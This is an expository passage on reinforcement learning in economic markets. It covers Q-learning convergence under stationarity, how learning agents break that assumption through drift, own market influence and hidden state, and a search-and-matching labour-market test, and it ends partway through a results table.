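# Reinforcement learning in markets shaped by the learners: the stationarity assumption, how it fails and how models repair it

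## Markov decision processes and what a fixed environment makes possible

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program learns, by trial and error, which actions earn the most reward over time. Programs trained this way play Go, price hotel rooms and dispatch taxis. Economists use these methods to solve models too large for older numerical techniques and to simulate markets whose buyers, sellers and workers learn from experience.

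The standard theory covers one learner in an environment whose rules do not change. Markets fit this description badly because prices, wages and vacancy rates depend on what all the participants do, so the rules each one faces change as the participants learn. How much this undermines the theory depends on what a fixed environment makes possible, which the example of a single seller is enough to show.

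### A seller that learns its price

Suppose the owner of a coffee stall decides each morning whether to charge full price or offer a discount. The stall is busy when the regular customers are around and quiet when they have drifted away. The owner does not know how customers respond to prices and can only try different prices and record what happens.

The situation on a given day is the *state* $s$ (busy or quiet). The choice is the *action* $a$ (full price or discount), and the day's profit is the *reward* $r(s,a)$. The *transition probabilities* $P(s'\mid s,a)$ give the chance that tomorrow's state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future profits count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a profit tomorrow counts for 0.9 of the same profit today, and a profit the day after for 0.81. The states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards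 and discount factor make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities for tomorrow's state depend only on today's state and action. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state.

| State | Price | Profit | Tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| busy | full | 1.0 | busy or quiet, 50:50 |
| busy | discount | −0.5 | busy |
| quiet | full | 0.2 | quiet |
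| quiet | discount | −0.5 | busy |

The numbers come from a bus-engine replacement problem that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses as a running example. A busy stall corresponds to a low-mileage engine, and offering a discount corresponds to replacing the engine.

Real sellers learn this way. Rawat describes a hotel revenue system that revised its estimates from realised returns during live operation, and a pricing project on the Chinese e-commerce site Tmall. The Tmall team trained its program on logged decisions by human pricing specialists, then ran field trials of 15 to 30 days on live traffic. The team did not use a simulator because no accurate one existed for e-commerce pricing.

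### One operator and one target

The owner wants the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted profits. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the best sum achievable after taking action $a$ in state $s$ today and acting optimally from tomorrow on. These numbers satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The first term is today's profit. The sum is the expected value of tomorrow's state $s'$, assuming the owner takes the best action $a'$ there, and $\gamma$ discounts that value by one day. Once the owner knows $Q^*$, the optimal policy is to pick the action with the larger $Q^*$ value in each state.

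$Q^*$ appears on both sides, so the equation defines it in terms of itself. We can treat the right-hand side as a procedure, called the Bellman operator $F$, that takes any table of guesses $Q$ and returns a new table, $FQ$. $Q^*$ is the table that $F$ leaves unchanged.

Now take two different tables of guesses, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and apply $F$ to both. The rewards cancel in the difference, because both tables use the same $r$. What remains is $\gamma$ times an average, with the same weights $P$, of differences between best entries. The gap between two maxima is never larger than the largest gap between the entries themselves, so

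$$\|FQ_1 - FQ_2\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|Q_1 - Q_2\|_\infty ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ stands for the largest absolute entry. Each application shrinks any disagreement to at most 0.9 of its former size. Two different tables therefore cannot both be left unchanged by $F$, and repeated application leads from any starting table to the same $Q^*$. This procedure is called value iteration.

For the stall, $Q^*$ on a busy day is 5.34 for the full price and 4.31 for a discount. On a quiet day it is 4.08 for the full price and 4.31 for a discount. The owner should therefore charge the full price on busy days and win the regulars back with a discount on quiet ones. If every entry in the table starts at zero, the largest error is 5.34. The first three applications of $F$ reduce it to 4.81, 3.91 and 3.52, and fifty reduce it to below 0.03. The table ranks the two prices correctly long before its values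 are accurate. After two applications, the quiet-day entries are 0.40 for the discount and 0.38 for the full price, which are far too low but already in the correct order.

### Reaching the target from noisy samples

Value iteration needs $P$ and $r$, which the owner does not have. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, replaces the unknown average over tomorrow's states with the one state that actually turned up:

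$$Q_{t+1}(s_t,a_t) = Q_t(s_t,a_t) + \alpha_t\Big[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_t(s_{t+1},a') - Q_t(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$ are the state, action and profit on day $t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state the next morning. The first two terms in the bracket form the sampled target. The step size $\alpha_t$ sets how far the old estimate moves toward it, and all other entries of the table stay as they were. Suppose the owner starts from zeros and uses a step size of 1/2 the first time a state and price occur together, 1/3 the second time, 1/4 the third:

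| Day | State, price | Profit | Next state | Sampled target | Step size | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | busy, full | 1.0 | quiet | 1.00 | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 2 | quiet, full | 0.2 | quiet | 0.20 | 1/2 | 0.100 |
| 3 | quiet, discount | −0.5 | busy | −0.05 | 1/2 | −0.025 |
| 4 | busy, full | 1.0 | busy | 1.45 | 1/3 | 0.817 |
| 5 | busy, full | 1.0 | quiet | 1.09 | 1/4 | 0.885 |

Day 3 shows how the value of a state affects the estimate for the action that led to it. The discount lost money, but it led to a busy stall, whose value in the table was already 0.5, so the target was only slightly negative. Later visits will raise the target.

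On day 5 the target was 1.09 because the regulars left. If they had stayed, it would have been 1.735. The two outcomes are equally likely, and their average, 1.4125, is the entry the Bellman operator would have computed from the same table. A single day's target is therefore off by about a third of a unit, but the errors average to zero. This is why Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, treat Q-learning as value iteration with noise.

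Averaging removes the noise if the step sizes shrink at the right rate. For each state and action, the step sizes must sum to infinity, $\sum \alpha = \infty$, so that the estimate can recover from any starting value, and their squares must have a finite sum, $\sum \alpha^2 < \infty$, so that the accumulated noise dies out. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... meets both conditions.

### What the theorem assumes, and the line that drift breaks

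Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that under these conditions the estimates converge to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if rewards are also bounded and every action is tried infinitely many times in every state. The theorem covers finite problems with a separate table entry for each pair of state and action. Watkins had already shown that the estimates may fail to converge with other representations, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to the neural networks that most large applications use.

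Watkins and Dayan assume that the mean reward and the transition probabilities depend only on the state and the action, and therefore not on the date. Of their assumptions, this one matters most for markets, but it is easy to miss because it appears in the set-up of the problem, before the theorem.

Jaakkola and colleagues make it easy to find where the proof uses this. They subtract $Q^*$ from both sides of the update and follow the error $\Delta_t = Q_t - Q^*$. At the entry under revision, in the notation used here,

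$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\,\Delta_t + \alpha_t\big[(FQ_t - Q^*) + w_t\big],$$

where $w_t$ is the sampling noise, with mean zero. Because $Q^* = FQ^*$, the term $FQ_t - Q^*$ equals $FQ_t - FQ^*$, and the shrinking property makes it no larger than $\gamma$ times the current largest error. Every update thus pulls the error toward something smaller, plus noise that averages out.

Let the rewards or transitions drift, so that day $t$ has its own operator $F_t$. The bracket now contains

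$$F_tQ_t - Q^* = (F_tQ_t - F_tQ^*) + (F_tQ^* - Q^*).$$

The first part still shrinks. The second part is the mismatch between today's market and the old target $Q^*$, and its size does not depend on how close $Q_t$ is to $Q^*$. Its mean need not be zero, so smaller steps will not average it away. Measuring the error against a moving target $Q^*_t$ does not remove the problem, because each day then adds the target's own movement, $Q^*_t - Q^*_{t+1}$, to the error.

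The original proof shows the same failure more concretely. In this picture, the owner records each day's state, price, profit and next state on a card and stacks the cards. Watkins and Dayan define a game played with this deck. To choose a price in some state, the player searches down from the top for a card with that state and price, accepts it with a probability equal to its step size, and otherwise keeps looking. The player then collects the profit on the accepted card and moves to its next state, with only the older cards left to play. Watkins and Dayan prove that the Q-table after $n$ days is exactly the optimal table for the game with $n$ cards. Q-learning therefore always solves the deck's game exactly, and convergence follows if the deck comes to resemble the real market. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, rework this step for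 students and show that it requires a classical averaging theorem by Robbins and Monro, which applies to draws that all share one mean.

Suppose that after some months the neighbouring stalls begin to match discounts with their own, so that a quiet-day discount brings the regulars back only half the time. The owner should now charge the full price on quiet days as well, which makes a quiet stall worth 2.00, while continuing to discount would make it worth 1.75. But the deck holds cards from both periods. If the two periods have equal weight, discounts in the deck work three times in four, which was true in neither period, and at that rate discounting is still the right choice. The falling step sizes also make the recovery slow. An estimate that is a plain average of 1,000 old observations needs 1,000 new ones just to get halfway to a new mean. With a constant step size, old observations lose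 their influence faster, but the estimate never stops fluctuating.

Small or temporary drift does less harm. *MDPs in Varying Environments* calls two sets of transition probabilities $\varepsilon$-close if, for every state and action, the absolute differences between them add up to at most $\varepsilon$. *Q-learning in Generalized ε-MDPs*, part of the same 2002 paper by Szita, Takács and Lőrincz, shows that Q-learning still ends up near the optimum when $\varepsilon$ is small. The change in the stall's discount is not small, since it has size 1 out of a possible 2. If the second part of the bracket never exceeds some amount $b$, the recursion above keeps the long-run error within $b/(1-\gamma)$, which is ten times $b$ for the stall. The two quiet-day entries in the original problem differ by only 0.23, so in the worst case a lasting misfit of little more than 0.01 could reverse their order.

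If the drift dies out, the full guarantee returns. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) proves convergence to $Q^*$ with probability 1 when the gap between the changing operators and one true operator shrinks to zero. Both results assume a fixed problem that the changing ones stay near or approach, and neither shows that a market full of learners has one.

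The environment may also have to stay fixed for a long time. According to results that Rawat collects, the worst-case number of samples that plain Q-learning needs grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99, an ordinary value for a quarterly economic model, multiplies that bound by 10,000.

### Three meanings of "stationary"

The word "stationary" turns up in all the literatures that meet in this subject, attached to different things.

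A *stationary environment* has transition probabilities and a reward function that do not change over time. The convergence proof needs this assumption. When the assumption fails, the learner faces a sequence of MDPs. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), for instance, models gradual change through a hidden parameter that shifts the transition probabilities while the agent is learning.

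A *stationary policy* applies the same rule every day, regardless of history. David Blackwell proved in 1965 that a discounted problem with finitely many actions in a stationary environment always has an optimal policy of this kind. As long as the environment stays fixed, the policy used during learning need not be stationary. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) studies a learner whose behaviour changes with every update of its table, and shows that getting within $\xi$ of $Q^*$ takes a number of samples that grows roughly like $1/\xi^2$. The bound requires only that, under some policy, every state can be reached from every other.

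A *stationary distribution*, or steady state, describes how often each state occurs once a policy has run for a long time. Under the original optimal policy, a busy stall stays busy half the time and a quiet one always recovers, so in the long run the stall is busy on two days out of three and earns 0.5 a day on average. If a thousand independent stalls followed this policy, about 667 would be busy on any given day. When economists call a market stationary, they often mean that its totals stay constant while individuals keep changing state.

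Even in a fixed environment, the probability of each state can change from day to day. A stall that is busy on the first day is busy with probability 0.5 on the second, 0.75 on the third and 0.625 on the fourth, and the probability eventually settles near two thirds. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally distinguishes a random process whose joint distributions are the same at every date from a transition law that does not change with time. From here on, "stationary" on its own refers to the environment.

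### Prices as outcomes: the economic vocabulary

An *aggregate* is a market-wide quantity, such as a price or a vacancy rate, that everyone's actions produce together. Aggregates are *endogenous*, meaning that the agents' own behaviour determines them inside the model. (Econometricians also use "endogeneity" for a related problem in statistical estimation, which is not the sense here.)

We can define the other terms with an example of two farms selling apples to one town. If the farms bring $q_1$ and $q_2$ crates, the price is $p = 12 - (q_1 + q_2)$, and growing $q$ crates costs a farm $q^2/2$.

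A *price-taker* treats aggregates as unaffected by its own actions. At price $p$, a price-taking farm maximises $pq - q^2/2$ by supplying $q = p$ crates. In a *competitive equilibrium*, every participant optimises as a price-taker and supply equals demand at the prevailing price. Here $p = 12 - 2p$, so the price is 4 and each farm sells 4 crates and earns 8.

With only two farms, though, each can see that bringing fewer crates raises the price. This ability to move an aggregate in one's own favour is called *market power*. A *best response* is the policy that does best given how the others behave. If the rival brings 4 crates, the best response is to bring 2⅔, which raises the price to 5.33 and the farm's profit from 8 to 10.67. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every participant plays a best response to the rest. Here, each farm brings 3 crates, the price is 6 and each farm's profit is 13.5. The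 town and the costs are the same as in the earlier equilibrium, but the price is 50% higher because each farm now takes the other's crates as given instead of the price.

The two fields also use the word "model" differently. Rawat notes that an economist's model specifies preferences, beliefs, constraints and an equilibrium concept, while a reinforcement-learning researcher uses the word for the pair $P$ and $r$. An algorithm that learns without explicitly representing $P$ and $r$ is therefore called "model-free", even if an economist is using it to solve a structural model. The meaning of "policy" also differs, since economists usually use it for a rule set by a government or central bank.

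The term "environment" causes the most trouble because in reinforcement learning it covers everything outside the agent, including other agents and the process that clears the market. The coffee stall's $P$ and $r$ therefore incorporated the pricing rules of every rival on the street, and the convergence theorem applied only while no rival changed its prices in response to what it learned.

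## Three ways a market of learners breaks the assumption

A market of learners can break the stationarity assumption in three ways, which researchers usually group together by saying that the learners make one another's environment non-stationary. *Drift* occurs when other agents change their policies and so change the transition probabilities or rewards that one agent faces. *Own influence* can occur even in a stationary simulation, if the simulation lets the agent move a price that a participant of its size could not move in the real market. *Hidden state* means that the agent does not observe enough to predict what comes next, which can happen even if nobody is learning and the agent is tiny. Repairing one of these failures can leave the other two in place, so a modeller should find out which are present before changing the algorithm.

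### Drift: the other agents' policies

Game theorists describe several agents in one environment as a *Markov game*. It resembles an MDP, except that the next state and each agent's reward depend on everyone's actions. Write $P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})$ for the transition probabilities, where $a_i$ is the action of agent $i$ and $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the others. An agent that runs a single-agent algorithm keeps no record of $a_{-i}$. The transition probabilities it effectively faces at date $t$ are an average over what the others might do:

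$$P_i^t(s'\mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}) \prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j^t(a_j\mid s)$$

The product is the probability that the others, following their current policies $\pi_j^t$, choose the combination $a_{-i}$. The agent's effective reward is averaged in the same way. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) call the resulting decision problem the player's induced MDP in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*.

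The rules of the game, $P$, do not change over time, but $P_i^t$ changes whenever another agent updates its policy in a way that affects the next state. In the coffee-stall example, let $m$ be the probability that the neighbour also discounts on a quiet day, so that the owner's discount brings the regulars back with probability $1-m$. With the profits from the earlier table, discounting on quiet days is the better policy when $m$ is below about 0.47. An owner who correctly learned to discount when $m$ was 0.2 has the wrong policy once $m$ reaches 0.6, even though the customers behave as before.

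The formula also limits how fast the environment can drift. For any state and action, the absolute changes in $P_i^t$ add up to no more than the total absolute change in the other agents' action probabilities. Rivals that learn slowly therefore cause slow drift, but slow drift can still add up to a large change over a thousand days.

If the neighbour stops learning, $m$ becomes a constant and the owner faces an ordinary MDP again. A modeller can therefore test for drift by saving everyone's policies at some point in training, freezing all but one, and letting that agent continue learning. If its estimates settle against frozen opponents but not against ones that are still learning, the problem is drift. The reverse experiment freezes the agent and lets the others learn. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that an agent's expected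 return can change while its own policy and the game stay the same. This happens to an owner who keeps discounting as $m$ rises.

Drift can also affect rewards alone. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) studies games in which each player's state depends only on that player's own actions, and players affect one another only through rewards. Farms with separate storehouses and a common market are an example. A test of transition probabilities alone would not detect the drift in their rewards.

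### A cobweb market

Growers who plant before they know the price have to act on a forecast, and this alone can make a market unstable. Economists have studied the problem since the 1930s under the name of the *cobweb model*. Suppose that growers who expect a price $e$ plant $1.2e$ crates between them, and that $Q$ crates sell at a price of $10-Q$. The realised price is then

$$p = 10 - 1.2\,e .$$

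The forecast is correct only if $e = 10 - 1.2e$, which gives $e = 10/2.2 \approx 4.55$. Whether the growers' forecast reaches this value depends on how they learn. The table shows two groups that both start by expecting 5. One group always expects the last price to repeat, and the other moves its forecast halfway to the latest price.

| Season | Forecast (last price) | Realised price | Forecast (half the gap) | Realised price |
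|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 5.20 | 4.50 | 4.60 |
| 3 | 5.20 | 3.76 | 4.55 | 4.54 |
| 4 | 3.76 | 5.49 | 4.55 | 4.55 |

The last-price growers alternate between planting too much, which lowers the price, and planting too little, which raises it, and they overshoot a little further each time. After thirteen seasons the formula gives a negative price. If the price were fixed, the same rule would find the right forecast after one season, sooner than any slower rule.

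To see where the difference comes from, write both rules in the form of the Q-learning update, with a step size $\alpha$:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \alpha\,(p_t - e_t)$$

Let $b$ be the slope of the price response, here 1.2, and let $d_t$ be the distance between the forecast and its equilibrium value. A forecast that is too high by $d_t$ produces a price that is too low by $b\,d_t$. The gap $p_t - e_t$ is therefore $-(1+b)\,d_t$, and

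$$d_{t+1} = \big[1 - \alpha(1+b)\big]\,d_t .$$

The distance shrinks if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires $0 < \alpha < 2/(1+b)$. For $b = 1.2$ the upper limit is about 0.91. Expecting the last price means $\alpha = 1$, so the factor is −1.2 and the error grows by a fifth every season. Closing half the gap means $\alpha = 0.5$, so the factor is −0.1 and the error shrinks to a tenth of its size every season. If everyone uses $\alpha = 1$, the market is stable only for $b < 1$.

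In the single-agent theory, the step size determines how well a learner averages out noise. In the cobweb market it also affects how the price behaves, because the price depends on everyone's forecasts. Step sizes that shrink toward zero eventually fall below the limit, so they work here for any positive $b$, though not in every market. For growers who forecast by least squares, an averaging method whose steps shrink over time, Rawat gives the condition that the response of the price to average expectations must be less than 1. In the cobweb market it is −1.2. In a speculative market where a forecast higher by 1 raised the price by 1.5, the factor in the recursion would be $1 + 0.5\alpha$, and no positive step size would bring the forecasts back to equilibrium.

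A market has *equilibrium consistency* when the aggregates that agents optimise against are the ones their behaviour produces. The growers' market has it at a forecast of 4.55 but not at 5, where they plant the optimal amount for a price of 5 and then sell at 4. The same inconsistency arises if a modeller removes drift by freezing the price at 5 and training a program against it. The program learns an optimal policy for this stationary environment, but a market full of such programs would not produce a price of 5.

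A correct forecast is not enough for an equilibrium either. If the growers planted 5 crates every season out of habit, the price would be 5 and a forecast of 5 would always be right, but growers who could count on that price would prefer to plant 6. An equilibrium needs both optimal behaviour and consistent aggregates. Learners may still not reach it. The last-price growers would stay at the equilibrium if they started exactly on it, but would move away if they started anywhere else.

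### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas described the same problem in 1976, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*. Governments at the time forecast the effects of new policies using equations that economists had fitted to past behaviour. Lucas objected that people's behaviour depends on their expectations, which depend on the policy in force. A new policy would therefore change the equations the forecast relied on.

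An economist who watches the last-price growers will find that they plant exactly 1.2 times last season's price. Suppose the government then promises to buy every crate at 6. If last season's price was 4, the economist's equation predicts 4.8 crates, but the growers plant 7.2 because they now expect a price of 6, whatever last season's price was.

The fitted equation has the same weakness as $P_i^t$ because it also averages over other people's current policies. The promise doesn't change the growers' costs or the buyers' demand, which correspond to the rules of the game $P$. Many economists concluded that a model should specify preferences and technology, then derive behaviour afresh for each policy.

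Lucas considered occasional changes in government policy and assumed that people understood the new rule. In a market of learners, each update by one participant acts as a small, unannounced policy change for all the others.

### What independent learners achieve

An *independent learner* runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the other learners as part of its environment. Researchers have long known that this approach ignores how the others' behaviour changes as they learn. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts algorithms by how they deal with this change. The simplest ignore it. Others forget old data, prepare for particular kinds of opponent, or learn a model of what the opponents do. The most elaborate assume that the opponents are also modelling them.

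*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) reported that independent learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings, but often do well enough in practice. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) illustrated the failure with rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first adapts in turn, and the cycle can continue indefinitely.

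The method has survived because it is easy to use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, notes that the method reuses single-agent code and scales easily. The book also reports strong results in some cooperative and competitive tasks, especially when the agents share parameters or something else stabilises their learning.

Theorists usually state guarantees for a learner in terms of its *regret*, the gap between what it earned and what the best fixed choice in hindsight would have earned. They have long known that in games with a single state, if every player's average regret goes to zero, their average play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a distribution over joint play from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a different action. The condition is weaker than Nash equilibrium, and efficient algorithms can meet it without the players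 communicating.

With several states the argument fails, because a player that had acted differently would also have reached different states, against opponents who were changing in the meantime. *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (2022) collects lower bounds for this setting. In a two-player zero-sum game with unknown transition probabilities and $H$ steps per episode, regret against an arbitrarily changing opponent can be of order $\min\{\sqrt{2^H T},\,T\}$ after $T$ episodes. For $H = 20$, a learner may make no real progress for roughly the first million episodes.

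*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) proves that the problem remains in general even if all the agents run the same well-designed algorithm. When the game is known, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee every agent vanishing average regret in all Markov games, even with only three players. This result assumes, as is widely believed, that no fast algorithm exists for PPAD, a class of problems that includes computing Nash equilibria. When the players do not know the game, the number of episodes they need can grow exponentially with the number of players, and this result needs no unproved assumption. Both results hold even if a central controller chooses all the policies, as long as the players randomise independently of one another within each episode.

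Yorulmaz and colleagues showed that, under a stronger version of the PPAD assumption, independent learners cannot find highly accurate coarse correlated equilibria in polynomial time for any fixed discount factor. They also constructed an independent algorithm that learns such equilibria in less than exponential time, without restrictions on the game. When the players learn the exact values of their actions after each episode, the algorithm's error bound shrinks like $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes and $H$ is the number of steps in each. Halving the bound takes about 2.5 times as many episodes when each has one step, and about 1,300 times as many when each has ten.

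These are worst-case results. Foster and colleagues prove theirs by building Markov games that encode arbitrary hard two-player games, and an apple market may not resemble those. But the theorems do rule out a general guarantee that a modeller could cite instead of checking the particular market.

The outcome can depend heavily on how often the agents get in each other's way. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of agents to reach a shared goal on square grids, in 19 combinations of grid size and crowding. On small, sparse grids, the agents learned to reach it together. As crowding increased, the rate at which they all arrived fell sharply toward zero. At the border between success and failure, coordination repeatedly collapsed and recovered.

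Yamaguchi attributes the pattern to drift in the effective transition probabilities, but measured that drift indirectly, through the variance of the Q-learning error (the bracket in the update rule). This measure is doubtful because on the most crowded grids the measured drift weakened even though the agents still failed to coordinate. When Yamaguchi removed the labels that told agents apart, the variance stayed low throughout, which Yamaguchi interprets as the drift having vanished. But by the formula above, identical agents that update together still change one another's transition probabilities. The agents also shared one neural network and one store of past experience, so they were independent only in how they acted. Freezing the policies is a more direct test for drift than measuring the variance of the error.

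### Own influence: a stationary environment with the wrong answer

If a single program does all the planting in the cobweb market, there is no drift, because no other program is learning. Planting $Q$ crates leads to a price of $10-Q$ every season, and the program can learn this from its own data.

The growers' planting rule implies that $Q$ crates cost $Q^2/2.4$ to grow. The program's profit is therefore $(10-Q)\,Q - Q^2/2.4$, which is highest at about 3.53 crates. These sell at 6.47 each, for a profit of 17.6. Price-taking growers with the same costs would plant 5.45 crates, sell them at 4.55 each and earn 12.4. The program has learned to restrict supply only because smaller harvests were followed by higher rewards.

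Whether this is a failure depends on the market being modelled. If one company owns all the fields, 6.47 is the correct price. If the program represents thousands of small growers, the price is 42% too high, and better training will only bring the program closer to the monopoly outcome. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *From Individual Learning to Market Equilibrium*, found the same problem in a simulated labour market, where a lone learner ended up hiring like a dominant employer.

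Good learning curves do not reveal it. Rawat also simulates a cobweb market, but with one agent setting all output, and notes that this monopoly version lacks the instability of the many-grower version. Over 500 periods, a learner that estimated the demand curve by least squares earned 4 to 6 units less profit than an oracle that knew the market's true parameters, while table-based Q-learning earned 840 to 990 less. The oracle is a monopolist too, so a small gap means the learner found the monopoly output quickly.

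A modeler can check whether a simulation gives an agent too much influence by changing the agent's action slightly, holding everyone else's fixed and measuring how far the aggregate moves. When the lone program plants 10% more, the price falls by 0.35. If one of 1,000 equal growers in the competitive market planted 10% more, the price would fall by about 0.0005. The simulated agent has too much influence if it moves the price much more than the participant it represents could.

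### Hidden state: when the current price is not enough

Suppose instead that there are very many growers and that none of them ever changes its forecasting rule. Half of them expect the last price. The other half are more cautious and close only a quarter of the gap each season. The price depends on the average forecast, so when that average is 5, the price is 4. But there are different ways to arrive at an average of 5:

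| Forecasts today (last-price growers, cautious growers) | Price today | Forecasts next season | Price next season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 4.00 | 4 and 4.75 | 4.75 |
| 4 and 6 | 4.00 | 4 and 5.50 | 4.30 |

Both rows have the same price today but different prices next season. The market as a whole is Markov, since the two forecasts together determine everything that follows, but the price alone is not. A learner that treats the price as its state will see the same state lead to different outcomes, and may mistake this for noise or drift.

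Large economic models have this problem on a bigger scale. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) explains that when households differ in wealth and income, prices depend on a Markov process for the entire distribution of households. No household observes that distribution. *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (2025) points out that, under certain regularity conditions, the full history of prices contains all the information agents need. In the two-group market, two prices are enough, because last season's price equals the last-price growers' current forecast, and today's price then reveals the other group's forecast. In a large model the necessary history can be infinitely long, so the paper starts by letting agents condition on current prices alone, though it acknowledges that the true process is not Markov in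 those prices.

A researcher can check for hidden state by freezing every policy and testing whether older prices improve a forecast of the next price that already uses the current one. The policies have to be frozen because drift would also make older prices informative. A simulation can have all three failures at once, and the same symptoms can return after a partial repair.

| Failure | Symptom | Type of repair |
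|---|---|---|
| Drift | Estimates keep moving while the others learn and settle once the others freeze; the return of an unchanged policy shifts | Adjust the aggregate gradually until it is consistent with behaviour, or train with information about the other agents' policies |
| Own influence | Learning settles, but at a price that favours the agent; a small change in its action visibly moves the aggregate | Make the agent take the aggregate as given, then update the aggregate until it matches what the agents produce |
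| Hidden state | With all policies frozen, older prices still help to predict the next one | Let agents condition on past prices or on facts about the distribution, or use an equilibrium concept that allows for limited forecasts |

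## Choosing what the agent takes as given: a labour-market test

As with the lone program in the cobweb market, an agent can have too much influence over a price and still show good learning curves. The error is easiest to see in a market whose correct outcome the modeller already knows. Chen and Zhang set up such a test with a standard labour-market model. They first computed the equilibrium for firms too small to affect market conditions, then let a single program learn the firm's part. With one learner there is no drift, so any gap between the learned outcome and the equilibrium must come from what the program could control, how it weighed costs, or how well it was trained.

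### A market where hiring takes time

In a *search-and-matching model*, firms and unemployed workers need time to find each other, so vacancies and unemployment exist side by side. The workforce has size 1, of which a share $l$ is employed and $u = 1-l$ is unemployed. The firm posts $v$ vacancies each quarter at a cost of $c$ each. *Market tightness* is the number of vacancies per unemployed worker, $\theta = v/u$. In a tight market, workers find jobs quickly and firms wait longer to fill their vacancies. The probability of filling a vacancy within a quarter is $q(\theta) = a\theta^{-\phi}$, which falls as tightness rises. A fraction $\lambda$ of jobs ends every quarter, so employment follows

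$$l_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,l_t + q(\theta_t)\,v_t .$$

The firm produces $f(l) = A\,l^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha < 1$, so each additional worker adds less output than the one before. Its profit is $f(l) - wl - cv$. Workers and the firm bargain over the wage, which comes out as

$$w = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta(1-\alpha)}\,f'(l) + (1-\eta)\,b + \eta\,\theta\,c ,$$

where $f'(l)$ is the output that one more worker adds, $\eta$ is the workers' bargaining power and $b$ is the unemployment benefit. The first term reflects what a worker produces, and the second what the worker would receive without a job. The third is there because replacing a worker costs the firm more in a tight market, which strengthens the worker's hand.

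A small firm takes tightness as given because tightness depends on the vacancies of all firms together. It does not take its own wage as given. When the firm grows, its workers' marginal product falls, and the first term of the wage falls with it. The firm allows for this when it decides how many people to employ. "Price-taker" therefore refers only to tightness in this model, and a modeller who froze the wage as well would be solving a different problem. The firm's best long-run workforce satisfies

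$$f'(l) - w - w'(l)\,l = \frac{(r+\lambda)\,c}{q(\theta)} ,$$

where $r$ is the interest rate. The left side is what one more worker adds to profit each quarter, including the slightly lower pay of everyone else. The right side is the quarterly cost of having hired that worker.

Chen and Zhang chose the parameters to match Japan. They set $A = 1$, $\alpha = 2/3$, $\phi = 0.6$, $\lambda = 0.0144$ and $r = 0.01$, with a benefit equal to 60% of the wage. They set $\eta$ equal to $\phi$, which in the standard search model leads firms to post the efficient number of vacancies. Japanese data put tightness at 0.78 and the quarterly chance of finding a job at 0.426, which together imply $a = 0.471$. The vacancy cost of 0.268 is the value that makes the hiring condition hold at a tightness of 0.78. (An earlier version of the paper has a cost of 0.273 and an equilibrium tightness of 0.767.)

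In this equilibrium, 96.7% of the workforce is employed and a vacancy has a 55% chance of being filled within the quarter. The wage is 0.83, in units where full-employment output is 1. The three terms of the wage rule contribute about 0.51, 0.20 and 0.13 to it.

### One program in charge of the market

The program observes employment and unemployment each quarter and chooses a number of vacancies between 0 and 1. Its reward is the firm's profit, and its discount factor is 0.99, almost exactly $1/(1+r)$. Chen and Zhang trained it with *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions. One neural network, the critic, estimates the Q-value of each state and action. A second, the actor, picks the action, and training shifts the actor toward actions with higher estimated Q-values.

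In the naive version of the experiment, the simulation computes tightness from the program's own vacancies, as $\theta_t = v_t/(1-l_t)$. This formula matches the economic model's definition, but over five independent runs the reward levelled off and tightness settled near 0.1, about an eighth of the benchmark.

Poor training does not explain the gap. By our own calculation from the published parameters, the firm earns far more at the low tightness than at the benchmark:

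| | Benchmark | Naive, filling probability capped at 1 | Naive, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightness | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Unemployment | 3.3% | 11.6% | 7.1% |
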